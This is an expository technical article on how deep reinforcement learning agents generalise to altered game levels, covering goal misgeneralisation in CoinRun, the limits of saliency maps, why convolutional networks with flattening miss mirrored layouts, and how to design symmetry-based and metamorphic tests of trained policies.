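In CoinRun, a side-view platform game, the character starts at the left of a computer-generated level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still dodged and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps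 its skills in new levels but pursues the wrong goal.

The layout differs from level to level, so the agents could not do this with a memorised sequence or a set of remembered positions. The remaining explanation is a strategy with the wrong target. There were at least two possible targets, going right or reaching the wall. To distinguish between them, the experimenters made the end wall permeable. The agents reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, which supports "go right".

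The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and in a set of 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its values.

The share of coins collected would have hidden most of this. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), agents trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, but an agent that couldn't see the coin would have picked it up 55.50% of the time, because it often lay on the way. The difference could come from the trained agents being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

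In a mirrored CoinRun level, an agent that goes right would start at the right-hand end and run into the wall beside it. This is a prediction, because Langosco and colleagues moved the coin but did not mirror the levels. Their result does show that an agent can fail on a changed level without having lost its skill.

Another of their games resembles the test with an added object. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters provided twice as many keys as chests instead, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which show the keys it is carrying. Unlike the Ms Pacman agent, which had passed by an extra pellet, this agent pursued the extra keys wherever they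 were, so it had learned something general about keys, although it valued them too much.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure whether an agent was pursuing a goal or repeating a habit. In a small grid, they calculated how likely a path would be if the agent were heading for some square, and how likely it would be under a mixture of arbitrary rules for moving. The probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 both for a policy that walked to where the goal used to be and for one that found the goal wherever it was. It was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one path and got stuck when its starting place moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, so researchers still have to rely on altered levels for evidence there.

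Small changes to the training levels can correct the goal an agent learns. Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level. In a maze game where the target was a piece of cheese, though, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept heading for the top right corner until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area during training.

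### Why a map of attention is not an explanation

Many researchers have tried to explain agents' behaviour directly from their networks using saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. One way to make such a map is to blur a small patch of the screen, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this across the whole screen.

Saliency maps can reveal a crude shortcut. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes networks that learned to imitate an expert player from frames with "hint pixels" along the top, which showed the expert's most likely action. In all three games tested, the maps clearly distinguished these networks from networks trained with random hint pixels. However, the experimenters had planted this shortcut themselves, so they knew what to look for.

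The maps for Pong were misleading because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would have concluded that the agent was playing for sensible reasons. A highlighted region affects the output, but the highlighting doesn't show what information the network takes from it or how the network combines that information with the rest of the image.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested such readings by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a well-known claim holds that agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim for it. The map of their agent was bright at the tunnel. If the agent was aiming at tunnels, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when they mirrored the bricks. It didn't, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle. Shifting the bricks left made the tunnel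 less prominent on the map, and shifting them right made it more prominent. This suggests that the network's response depended on the tunnel's position on the screen. But the experiment measured the map and not the score, so it doesn't show how well the agent would have played on a mirrored screen.

Atrey and colleagues tested an agent's behaviour in Amidar, a maze game. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character, possibly because the agent used the score to look up its next action. They froze the score, made it count down, reset it from time to time or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned fewer points, by an amount that varied with the change, mostly because it died early. So it did depend on the displayed score, as the Sonic agents did on theirs. But the score stayed nearly as bright on the map throughout, so the map could not be used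 to predict which changes would hurt the agent.

Researchers seldom ran such tests at the time. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) combine the maps with experiments in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency on each object and track the totals as the agent learns. They call these totals attention, which here means only an object's share of the influence on the output. In Breakout, attention first moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before the agents began to play noticeably better. In agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action values from a store of past play, attention then returned to the bricks, whose share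 rose to about 60%. In agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn from fresh play, the bricks' share stayed near 20%.

Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents were hardly affected. Changes to the score display and the wall, which had received little attention, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Changing the bricks' colour doesn't move anything, so the result is at best indirect evidence about mirrored levels. But it shows that agents with similar scores can depend on different things. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored about 400 points in the normal game, and QR-DQN's fragility showed only when the bricks changed colour.

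In a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned nothing, the agents still paid attention to that ball and sometimes chased it. Swapping the colours of the two balls did not change their preferences. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that it is impossible to tell from attention profiles alone whether a policy uses what it attends to, so they ran these behavioural tests.

### How a policy can do both

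A policy can mix a learned strategy with memorisation. The CoinRun agents had learned a general way of getting past obstacles but tied it to a fixed direction. The Simple Zelda agents that used the character's drawing to keep going left had combined a shortcut with a fixed direction.

An example adapted from Song and colleagues shows why reward in training doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the best action is a = Ps, where s is the state and P is a matrix. The agent doesn't see s. It sees two coded copies, As and Bs. The code A is the same in every level, while B belongs to one level only. Both codes preserve all the information, so that AᵀA = BᵀB = I, where I is the identity matrix. Now take a policy that gives weight α to the general copy and the rest to the other:

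action = αPAᵀ(As) + (1 − α)PBᵀ(Bs) = αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps

The action is perfect for every α, so all these policies earn the same reward on this level. With α = 1 the policy has learned only what holds on every level, with α = 0 it has learned only this level, and with α = 0.5 it has learned an equal mix of the two. In a new level with a different code B′, the last term becomes (1 − α)PBᵀB′s, which is generally wrong, and the error grows with 1 − α, the share that the policy memorised.

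Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, cannot remove the level-specific part in a simple one-step version of the problem. Only α = 1 gives the best result across all possible levels. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the coin" worked equally well when the coin was always at the right-hand end. The few levels with a coin elsewhere made "go to the coin" the better rule.

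## Why does training on pixels not teach the symmetry by itself?

The CoinRun agents' problem came from the levels, so any learner would have faced it. The usual networks add another difficulty because they store most of what they learn about the left side of the screen separately from what they learn about the right.

### A filter works at every position but not at every angle

A convolutional layer slides the same small filter over the whole picture. In one dimension, with pixels x and filter weights w, its output at position i is

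y(i) = Σ w(k) x(i + k)

where k runs over the width of the filter, for instance −1, 0 and 1. If the whole picture shifts d pixels to the right, the output becomes

Σ w(k) x(i + k − d) = y(i − d)

which is the old output shifted by the same d pixels. Convolution is therefore equivariant to shifts. A filter that has come to detect keys in the left half of a room also detects them in the right half.

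Mirroring replaces x(i) with x(−i), and the output is then

Σ w(k) x(−i − k) = Σ w(−k) x(−i + k)

The right-hand side is the output of the mirrored filter, w(−k), at position −i of the original picture. In general, this equals the original filter's output at that position only if the filter is its own mirror image. The same goes for quarter turns in two dimensions. To detect a pattern in several orientations, a network needs a filter for each, and it learns those filters only if the training pictures contain those orientations.

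In a tile game, mirroring a level affects the network's response to single objects less than its response to arrangements of objects. The game still draws each key the usual way round, so a filter that detects keys keeps working. But deeper layers respond to larger patches, such as a key two tiles to the left of the character, and in the mirrored level that key is two tiles to the right.

Even for shifts, real networks are only roughly equivariant. Many layers have a stride of more than one pixel, so they skip positions as they slide the filter. Suppose a filter's outputs along a row are 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0. With a stride of 2, the layer keeps the first, third and fifth, which are all 0, and loses the detection. If the picture shifts one pixel to the right, the layer keeps 0, 9, 0. The IMPALA network, a 15-layer design that many recent agents use, halves the width and height of the picture three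 times, so only a shift by a multiple of eight pixels moves its final grid by whole cells.

The edges of the picture can also give a network information about position. A filter centred on an edge pixel reaches beyond the picture, and networks usually fill the missing part with zeros. This changes the filter's response near the edge, and later layers can pass that change inwards. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Impoola* that convolutional layers can use these zeros to learn absolute positions. A network may therefore be able to tell the left half of the screen from the right half in the layers before those that choose an action.

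### Flattening gives each position its own weights

After the last convolution, the usual network flattens its grids into one long list of numbers. In the fully connected layer that follows, each unit has a separate weight for every number in the list. In the Atari network described at the start, 3,136 numbers feed 512 units, which takes about 1.6 million weights. A key on the left and a key on the right produce the same filter response, but at different places in the list, so the layer multiplies them by different weights.

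The layer after the flattening holds most of the parameters in a typical network. Trumpp and colleagues count 626,256 parameters in the standard IMPALA network for 64 by 64 pixel images, and 83.76% of those parameters are in this layer. The baseline network in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) still flattens its last grid in the same way.

Image recognition is a cleaner test of the consequences than games are, because shifting a picture should not change the correct answer. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained seven convolutional networks to recognise small pictures shown at a single position on the left edge of a larger black canvas. All of them reached at least 95% accuracy there. When the same pictures appeared elsewhere on the canvas, most networks that had started from random weights did badly,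 and their accuracy fell after even a short shift. A network called VGG16, trained on 26 handwritten letters, scored about 5% across the canvas, compared with 3.8% for guessing.

### Five cells and a key

A small game shows how this happens. Each level is a row of five cells, and the character always starts in cell 3. The key is in cell 1 or 2 in every training level, and in cell 4 or 5 in the mirrored levels. The player makes one move, left or right, and earns a reward of 1 for moving towards the key.

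The input is five numbers x₁ to x₅, with a 1 in the character's cell, a 1 in the key's cell and 0 elsewhere. A single linear layer computes

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

and the agent goes left with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). When it goes left and earns the reward, a simple policy-gradient method changes each weight in the direction that makes "left" more likely. The derivative of log p with respect to wᵢ is (1 − p)xᵢ, so with a step size of 1 the update is

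new wᵢ = old wᵢ + (1 − p) xᵢ

The table starts from small arbitrary weights and follows two games in which the agent happens to go left.

| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ (character) | w₄ | w₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | −0.200 | 0.000 | 0.300 | −0.100 |
| After a game with the key in cell 1 | 0.575 | −0.200 | 0.475 | 0.300 | −0.100 |
| After a game with the key in cell 2 | 0.575 | 0.232 | 0.907 | 0.300 | −0.100 |

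The last two weights never change because their inputs are 0 in every training level, which makes their gradients 0 too. After a million more games, they would still be 0.3 and −0.1. Some training methods shrink all weights slightly at each step, which would pull these two towards zero but would not teach the agent anything about keys.

The weight on the character's own cell grows fastest because its input is 1 in every game. In a mirrored level with the key in cell 5, u is now 0.907 − 0.100 = 0.807, and the agent goes left with a probability of 69%. With the key in cell 4, the probability is 77%. Further training raises both probabilities. The agent ends up going left whenever its input shows the character. The Simple Zelda agents made the same kind of error on a larger scale when they went to the side where the key used to be.

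### What changes when convolutional layers come first

With convolutional layers in front, the network can detect a key in cell 5 the first time one appears there, using the filter it learned from cells 1 and 2. The problem is now in the next layer. If the key filter outputs 0 wherever there is no key, its outputs for the right-hand cells are 0 throughout training, and the flattened layer's weights on those outputs keep their initial values.

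In practice, other filters usually respond to floor and walls on the right-hand side, and training adjusts the weights on those responses. But floor and walls are present in every game, so these weights behave like the weight on the character's cell and can only strengthen the tendency to go left.

An alternative to flattening is global pooling, which reduces each grid to a single number, its average or its maximum. A key then produces nearly the same number wherever it is. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a small demonstration in which networks tell a plus sign from a circle in a picture of 16 by 16 pixels. When the shapes appeared at positions that never occurred in training, a network that flattened the picture did little better than chance, while a convolutional network with global pooling lost no accuracy. The flattening network also had no convolutional layers, so the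 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

Pooling doesn't always work well. Biscione and Bowers raised VGG16's accuracy across the canvas to 98% by adding average pooling, but ResNet-50, which already includes an average pooling layer, still failed. Its errors formed a checkerboard, a type of pattern researchers generally attribute to strides.

In games, pooling seems to help agents on new levels. Trumpp and colleagues tested it on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. They replaced the flattening step in the IMPALA network with average pooling and left the convolutional layers unchanged. Their largest pooled network scored 17% higher than the IMPALA network on unseen levels, with 35% fewer parameters. On the easy setting, the two designs differed only slightly on the training levels and more on the unseen ones.

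Trumpp and colleagues also shifted the fish in the game Bigfish against a fixed background and measured how much the action probabilities changed. The probabilities changed substantially in the network with flattening and much less in the one with pooling. They suggest that this lower sensitivity may be central to the improvement. But pooling also removed about a million weights from a mid-sized version of the network and may have made training more stable, so the experiments don't isolate the cause. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise locates the bottleneck where the convolutional layers meet the dense ones, and reports that average pooling there matches or beats more elaborate designs.

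These results concern new layouts and shifted objects, and they probably do not extend to mirrored levels. After pooling, the network has no separate weight for each position, so the filters have to encode where the key is relative to the character. Suppose one filter covers all five cells of the example. When centred on the character, it has one weight for a key two cells to the left and another for a key two cells to the right. In training, the right-hand weight always multiplies 0, just as w₅ did. Pooling therefore lets the agent reuse what it has learned when the whole scene shifts, but not when it is mirrored.

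### Always going left earns full reward

J denotes the average reward that a policy earns on the training levels. In the five-cell game, "go towards the key" and "always go left" both have J = 1, as does every policy that goes left for keys in cells 1 and 2, whatever it does for keys in cells 4 and 5. There are four such policies in total, because there are two possible moves for a key in cell 4 and two for a key in cell 5. On the mirrored levels, one of the four wins every game, two win half and one wins none.

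More training can't separate these policies, because none of them makes an error that training could correct. Which one the agent learns depends on the network, its starting weights and the training method. In the example, the weight on the character's cell reached 0.907 after two games, while the two key weights reached 0.575 and 0.232, so the rule that ignored the key was quicker to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect this to be common, arguing that agents tend to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback.

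They also show that a network can favour one feature over another even when the reward doesn't distinguish between them. They trained an agent in mazes where the target was a yellow diagonal line, so nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. They then placed it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in its way.

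### The network could have represented the better rule

The linear layer in the five-cell game can play all four levels. With the weights 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1, it goes left for keys on the left and right for keys on the right. But the last two weights made no difference in any of the training levels.

The CoinRun network must have been able to learn the better rule too, since the agents made their mistake much less often when a few training levels had the coin elsewhere.

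Biscione and Bowers found the same for shifts in image recognition. They trained VGG16 on letters that appeared all over the canvas, and then on digits at a single location. It recognised the digits across the whole canvas with 96.8% accuracy. So a standard network can learn a general rule about position and apply it to new objects.

But this worked only when the earlier training was thorough. In another experiment, the canvas had nine areas and each letter appeared in only one of them. Training had covered every part of the canvas, yet the network recognised each letter only in its own area. When the letters A to S appeared everywhere except the upper right quarter, and T to Z appeared only there, the network again failed to recognise A to S in that quarter. This suggests that seeing enemies on both sides of the screen may not teach a game-playing agent what to do about a key on the right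 if it has seen keys only on the left.

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, found a comparable limit for rotation. They trained networks on handwritten digits turned to eight angles, but left out the upright version of one digit. If a network had learned rotation from the other nine digits and the seven tilted versions of the tenth, it should have recognised the tenth upright. A plain fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (which splits the picture into patches) all did far worse on the missing version than on ordinary test pictures. Adding more angles helped, but training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't.

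Their explanation uses a mathematical model of extremely wide networks. Such a network in effect classifies a new picture by its similarity to the training pictures, using a measure of similarity set by the network's design. An upright 5 gets the right label if it is close enough to the slightly tilted 5s and far enough from the other digits. The calculation uses the fact that all digits rotate in the same way only if the design includes it. Real networks are not infinitely wide, but the model matched their behaviour in the digit experiments.

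Both studies use labelled images, where a rotated or shifted object keeps its label. An agent in a rotated level has a harder task, because it also has to change its actions to match the rotation.

### What more levels achieve

Training on more levels helps agents solve new layouts, as it should if the trouble is missing information. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun to measure this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and tested them on levels they had never played. The small network has three convolutional layers, like Ye and colleagues' network, and the larger one is the IMPALA network. The figures are the percentages of training levels and, after the arrow, new levels that the agents solved, averaged over five runs.

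| Training levels | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 → 66.8 | 99.4 → 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 → 70.5 | 99.2 → 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 → 75.6 | 97.8 → 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 → 78.4 | 97.7 → 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 → 87.6 | 98.0 → 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 → 90.0 | 98.1 → 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, network size made no difference. With 2,000, the larger network scored 15 points higher on new levels, and with 16,000 it had almost closed the gap between training and test. Mazes needed more training levels. In a maze game where the agent saw only a nine-by-nine patch of cells, an agent trained on 1,000 levels scored 92.1% in training and 68.1% on new mazes, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 levels.

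*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones. Doubling or quadrupling the number of filters in each layer improved scores on new levels, while the small three-layer network almost completely failed to train. In many games, agents trained on more levels eventually scored higher on their training levels too, probably because the easy levels in a large, varied set prepare an agent for the hard ones.

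The same study shows that progress on a fixed set of levels can be misleading. Agents played levels in an unchanging order and moved on each time they finished one. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

### Thousands of levels can share one orientation

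All these test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so a small gap shows only that the agent can handle more levels of that kind. The agent could still fail on a level the generator would never make.

Every CoinRun level runs from left to right, so a training set contains no mirrored levels whether it has 100 levels or two million, which is about how many the agents with an unlimited supply encountered. The 98.3% in the table doesn't measure performance on mirrored levels, because the experiment didn't include any.

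The fixed direction also inflates ordinary scores. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained policies with the view of the game blanked out to find out what an agent could earn without playing properly. In CoinRun, such a policy averaged 5 points out of 10. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any reward, so the policy collected the coin in about half the levels. By comparison, the 67% that agents reached on new levels after training on 100 is not very impressive, although the two studies used slightly different versions of the game.

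Justesen and colleagues had already described this danger in 2018 as overfitting to the distribution of generated levels. Their generators could make about 10⁸ different easy levels for each game and about 10²⁴ hard ones. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, the generator always puts the player at the bottom and the goal at the top. Agents trained on gradually harder levels won 57% of the hardest generated ones. They always moved towards the goal, which Justesen and colleagues suspect was easy to learn because the goal was always at the top of the screen. The agents won none of the human-designed levels, even though the goal was in its usual place, so that failure must have other causes, which the researchers couldn't identify.

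In Zelda, the training levels' similarity to the test level mattered more than their number. Agents trained on four human-designed levels averaged 1.91 points on a fifth, while those trained on unlimited generated levels scored 0.96 at best. The comparison uses only one test level, and neither group played it well, since the maximum score is 8.

A generator can also produce some parts of a level in every orientation while keeping others fixed. In the maze game with the cheese, the program built the walls at random but always put the cheese in the top right corner. Judging whether a training set covers rotated levels therefore requires checking everything that affects which action is right, including where the player starts, where the goal is and which way enemies come from.

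Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of training on more orientations. A simulated robot arm had to reach a goal at the centre of a circle from a shoulder placed anywhere on the circle. They trained networks to copy a skilled policy with the shoulder at two, four or eight evenly spaced places, and tested them with the shoulder at any angle. Training scores were all about 1.17. Test scores were 0.39 with two places, 0.78 with four and 1.11 with eight.

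Their theory relates the loss to the distance between the rotations in training and the worst-placed rotation outside it:

κ = max over g of min over b of ‖ψ(g) − ψ(b)‖

Here g is any rotation, b is a rotation that occurs in training, and ψ turns each into a matrix. For plain rotations in two dimensions with n evenly spaced training angles, κ is 2 sin(90°/n), which is 1.41 for two angles, 0.77 for four and 0.39 for eight. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, and it relies on strict assumptions, but the measured scores follow the same order.

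Extra practice at the same angles helped much less. In a harder version of the task, where the arm's starting pose also varied, adding random starting poses at the original four shoulder positions raised the test score only from 0.39 to 0.49. The arm is an easier case than a turned game level, because the best joint movements stay the same when the whole scene rotates.

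## How can a test tell brittleness from a harder level?

When an agent's score falls on changed levels, either the agent is brittle or the levels are harder, and the score alone can't show which. The unfamiliar mazes that Ye and colleagues used in ordinary Zelda, for instance, may have been harder than the training mazes.

Rotation and mirroring have an advantage over other changes in such a test. If the game has the symmetry, a level and its mirror image are equally hard, for imperfect players as well as for the best ones. Mirroring each picture before a policy receives it, and each action before the game receives it, produces a player that wins the mirrored level exactly as often as the original policy wins the original level. So if an agent wins 90 of 100 games on the original levels and 10 of 100 on their mirror images, the drop can't be due to harder levels. Most of the work in a sound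 test is making sure that the symmetry holds and that nothing else has changed.

### Six steps and the mistakes they prevent

1. Check that the symmetry holds. The tester plays random moves on a level and the relabelled moves on its transformed copy, and compares positions and rewards after each move. If a platform level has been turned on its side, the two games drift apart at the first fall. A tester who skips this step may blame the agent for not reaching a ledge that nobody could reach.

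2. Pair each level with its own transformed copy. Both games should start from matching positions, and chance events should match too where the game allows it. If the transformed levels come from a different set, the agent may score lower just because that set has harder mazes.

3. Match the controls to the change. A tester who flips only the picture also has to swap left and right, as in the flipped-Atari tests mentioned earlier. Without the swap, an agent that handles mirrored levels perfectly would fail, and one that has memorised its presses and ignores the picture would pass.

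4. Keep the transformation out of training. This rules out flipped training pictures and training levels that happen to be mirror images of each other. It also rules out choosing the network or its settings by their results on the transformed levels. Otherwise the tester may credit the agent with coping with something new when it has practised it. Other transformations can let the practice in too, as the half turn did in Simple Zelda.

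5. Train a control agent in the same way, but only on the transformed levels. If it scores as well there as the first agent does on the originals, an agent of this kind can learn the transformed levels. If it also does badly, the fault may lie in the set-up, for instance in a crop that cut off an object, and the first agent's failure proves little.

6. Train several networks and report an interval. One network may do well or badly by luck, and the tester would then mistake a feature of that network for a feature of the training method.

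The tester can also run a quick check, with no training, by undoing the transformation in software: turning each picture back before the agent receives it and relabelling each move the agent chooses. The agent should then get its original score, apart from chance variation. If it doesn't, something other than the layout has changed, such as the controls or the way the game draws its objects.

Making a second change for comparison helps to narrow down the cause of a failure. In a Breakout test, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, and separately the score display and wall. The two changes covered about the same number of pixels, so the size of the changed area can't explain why only the bricks mattered. The researchers repeated the test on ten agents per algorithm after every million training steps.

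### How much three training runs can show

The study was about what a kind of training produces, so each trained network counts as one result, and there were three per condition. In Simple Zelda each network played 23,800 test games, which gives a very precise estimate of that network's win rate but doesn't add to the number of results.

The usual 95% interval for an average over n networks is

average ± t × s / √n

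where s is the standard deviation across the networks and t is a factor that grows as n shrinks. For three networks t is 4.30. The agents with the rotated view averaged 70.5% with a standard deviation of 10.4, so the interval runs from about 45% to 96%. For the full combination of changes, at 62.9% with a standard deviation of 3.6, it runs from about 54% to 72%. The intervals overlap widely, which is why the ranking of these two views is uncertain. Five networks with the same spread of 10.4 would have narrowed the first interval to between 58% and 83%, because t falls to 2.78.

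Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained five networks for each of their methods, and their results in the game Kangaroo show why a single run would not have been enough. Networks that received the objects' screen coordinates averaged 4,946 points, while networks of the same design that received coordinates relative to the player averaged 3,526. One of the five runs with screen coordinates scored 12,680, which raised that average. The interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results before averaging, reverses the order, with 3,435 for screen coordinates and 3,727 for relative coordinates.

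### Atari games altered through their memory

Mirroring a level inside the game requires access to the game's layout, which testers of old commercial games usually don't have. HackAtari, the collection of altered Atari games that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, instead changes values in the game's memory while it runs. An Atari game keeps the positions of its cars or enemies and many of its colours there. If a program overwrites the cars' positions after every frame, the game draws the cars in the new places and continues from there. The agent still receives ordinary pictures and presses the same buttons. But this method can only change what the game keeps in memory. *JAXtari* (2026) describes a newer collection of Atari-style games that researchers can edit directly.

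Most robustness tests make a game harder, which makes people do worse too. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues wanted variations that were no harder than the original game, and often simpler. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, one variation stops the traffic. The researchers tested agents with several learning algorithms and network designs, without training them further on the variations.

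People also played the original and varied versions of 15 of the games. Their scores rose on the variations in most of these games, while the agents' scores fell. Even the IMPALA agents lost more than half of their score on 10 of the 15. The paper reports that 160 people completed the study and that the analysis kept 128 of them, but its main text gives 134 participants. The difference between 128 and 134 is too small to affect the conclusion. If each person played only one game, though, either number leaves eight or nine people per game, so the result for any single game is much less certain than the overall pattern.

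HackAtari is strong evidence that agents can fail when a game has not become harder for people, but it is weak evidence about mirrored or rotated levels, because most of its variations change colours or rules and keep the orientation the same. How well an agent handles stopped cars may not predict how well it handles a mirrored road.

### Could an easier game be harder for a network?

The variations are not equally difficult, so a fall in score can reflect both the agent's brittleness and a change in the task. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues acknowledge this and address it by comparing agents with people. If people score higher on a variation than on the original, the task itself is unlikely to have become harder.

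Human scores are good but incomplete evidence of whether a variation is harder. People bring knowledge from outside the game, such as what a stationary car means, and they can adapt during play, while the agent's network stays fixed. Practice can also raise human scores when people play the variation second, so a careful comparison needs a group that keeps playing the original. Training a control agent on the variation would directly measure what the same learner can achieve there.

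Sometimes another agent provides that evidence without extra training. Derstroff and colleagues tried one HackAtari variation in each of ten games. The table gives the average scores in the original game and, after the arrow, in the variation, for three kinds of agent. One learned from pixels. The other two, a plain network and a transformer, received a list of objects with their screen coordinates. The plain network joins the whole list into one input, while the transformer compares the objects with one another.

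| Variation | Pixels | Coordinates, plain network | Coordinates, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stopped | 32 → 32 | 31 → 0 | 31 → 8 |
| Pong, opponent hidden | 17 → 17 | 18 → −19 | 18 → −20 |
| Boxing, positions switched | 92 → 91 | 93 → 93 | −11 → −11 |
| Kangaroo, random starting position | 6,188 → 6,006 | 4,344 → 4,318 | 4,946 → 4,828 |
| Ms Pacman, second level | 3,907 → 466 | 2,399 → 128 | 217 → 413 |

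In Freeway, the pixel agents kept their full score, so the road with stopped cars was not too hard to cross, and the plain network's fall from 31 to 0 was due to brittleness. In Ms Pacman, every agent that had learned the original game well lost about 90% of its score or more. The agents may all have been brittle, or the second level may be harder. Only testing people or agents trained on that level could show which.

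The Boxing variation is the closest in the table to a geometric transformation, and it did not affect the two kinds of agent that had learned to box. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because boxers circle each other during a match, so an agent probably meets its opponent on both sides in training. If so, the test breaks the fourth rule above.

The Pong result conflicts with earlier evidence. Pixel agents in the 2024 study by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues fell to random play when the opponent became invisible, but these five agents kept their score of 17. Either the newer agents had not learned to rely on the opponent's paddle, or the two set-ups differ in a way that affected the result. Either way, we can't conclude that every agent that learns Pong from pixels learns that shortcut.

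### How much of its skill does an agent keep?

Scores in different games are not comparable, and some games have negative scores. Suppose an agent averages 21 points in Pong, the highest possible score, and −17 in a variation. Dividing −17 by 21 gives −81%, which means nothing. Derstroff and colleagues measure both scores from the lowest possible one and call the result retained performance:

ρ = (r_var − r_min) / (r_org − r_min)

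Here r_org is the score in the original game, r_var is the score in the variation, and r_min is the minimum score. In Pong the minimum is −21, so the agent keeps (−17 + 21) / (21 + 21) = 4/42 of its performance, or about 10%. The transformer in the table fell from 18 to −20 when the opponent disappeared, so it keeps 1/39, or less than 3%.

How well this measure reflects skill depends on how close the game's minimum score is to a random player's score. In Pong the minimum is close to the −20.7 that random play scores, so an agent that keeps 10% has almost no skill left. In Boxing the score is punches landed minus punches taken, and it can go down to −100. An agent that falls from 92 to 0 keeps 100/192, or 52%, although it now lands no more punches than it takes. For games like Boxing, a random player's score is a better zero point.

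An agent that never learned the game can also retain a high percentage of its performance. The transformer in the table scores −11 in Boxing with or without the switch, so it retains 100% even though it loses both times. In Ms Pacman it retains 190%. The original score should therefore always appear beside the percentage.

Averages over games can hide collapses too. Derstroff and colleagues report that the pixel agents lost only 7% of their performance on the HackAtari variations, using the interquartile mean. But these agents kept just 12% in Ms Pacman and 16% in Frostbite, where the variation moves the ice floes the player jumps on. A plain average of the ten games' ratios gives a loss of about 18%. The interquartile mean keeps a single freak run from distorting the result, but in a study of failures it may discard the results that matter most. The same agents lost 88% when the whole picture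 shifted on the screen, so a good result on one kind of variation is weak evidence about another.

### Comparing answers when nobody knows the right one

Scores show that an agent did worse, but not where it went wrong. Finding its bad decisions would normally require knowing the right move in every position, which nobody knows for most games. Software testers have the same problem when they can't independently work out a program's correct output, and they deal with it by metamorphic testing. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines a metamorphic relation as a specification of how the output should change when the input changes in a known way.

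Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, give the example of a program that computes factorials. If it returns r for n, it should return r × (n + 1) for n + 1. A tester can check this without knowing any factorial. For a policy and a symmetry g, the corresponding relation is

π(ga | gs) = π(a | s)

which is equivariance written in terms of the policy's probabilities. A tester can check it without knowing the best move. Researchers have checked chess programs in a similar way.

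A policy needs no skill to satisfy the relation, since one that picks every move at random satisfies it perfectly. A good policy can also violate it harmlessly, for example by always going left in a corridor with a key at each end, even when the corridor is mirrored. *ReliabilityBench*, which tests agents built on language models, therefore compares the final state of the system rather than the agent's steps. For example, if two descriptions ask for the same meeting to be booked, both runs should end with it booked.

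Tappler and colleagues use reward to tell harmful violations from harmless ones. They trained agents in six versions of Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. The agents received a list of 69 or 117 numbers that describe, for instance, whether there is a wall to the north and in which direction the nearest pellet lies. The test then has three stages:

1. A program records 600 games and extracts simple rules from the agent's choices, such as "do not go north if there is a wall to the north". It keeps only rules that match the agent's behaviour at least 90% of the time and apply in at least 1% of situations.
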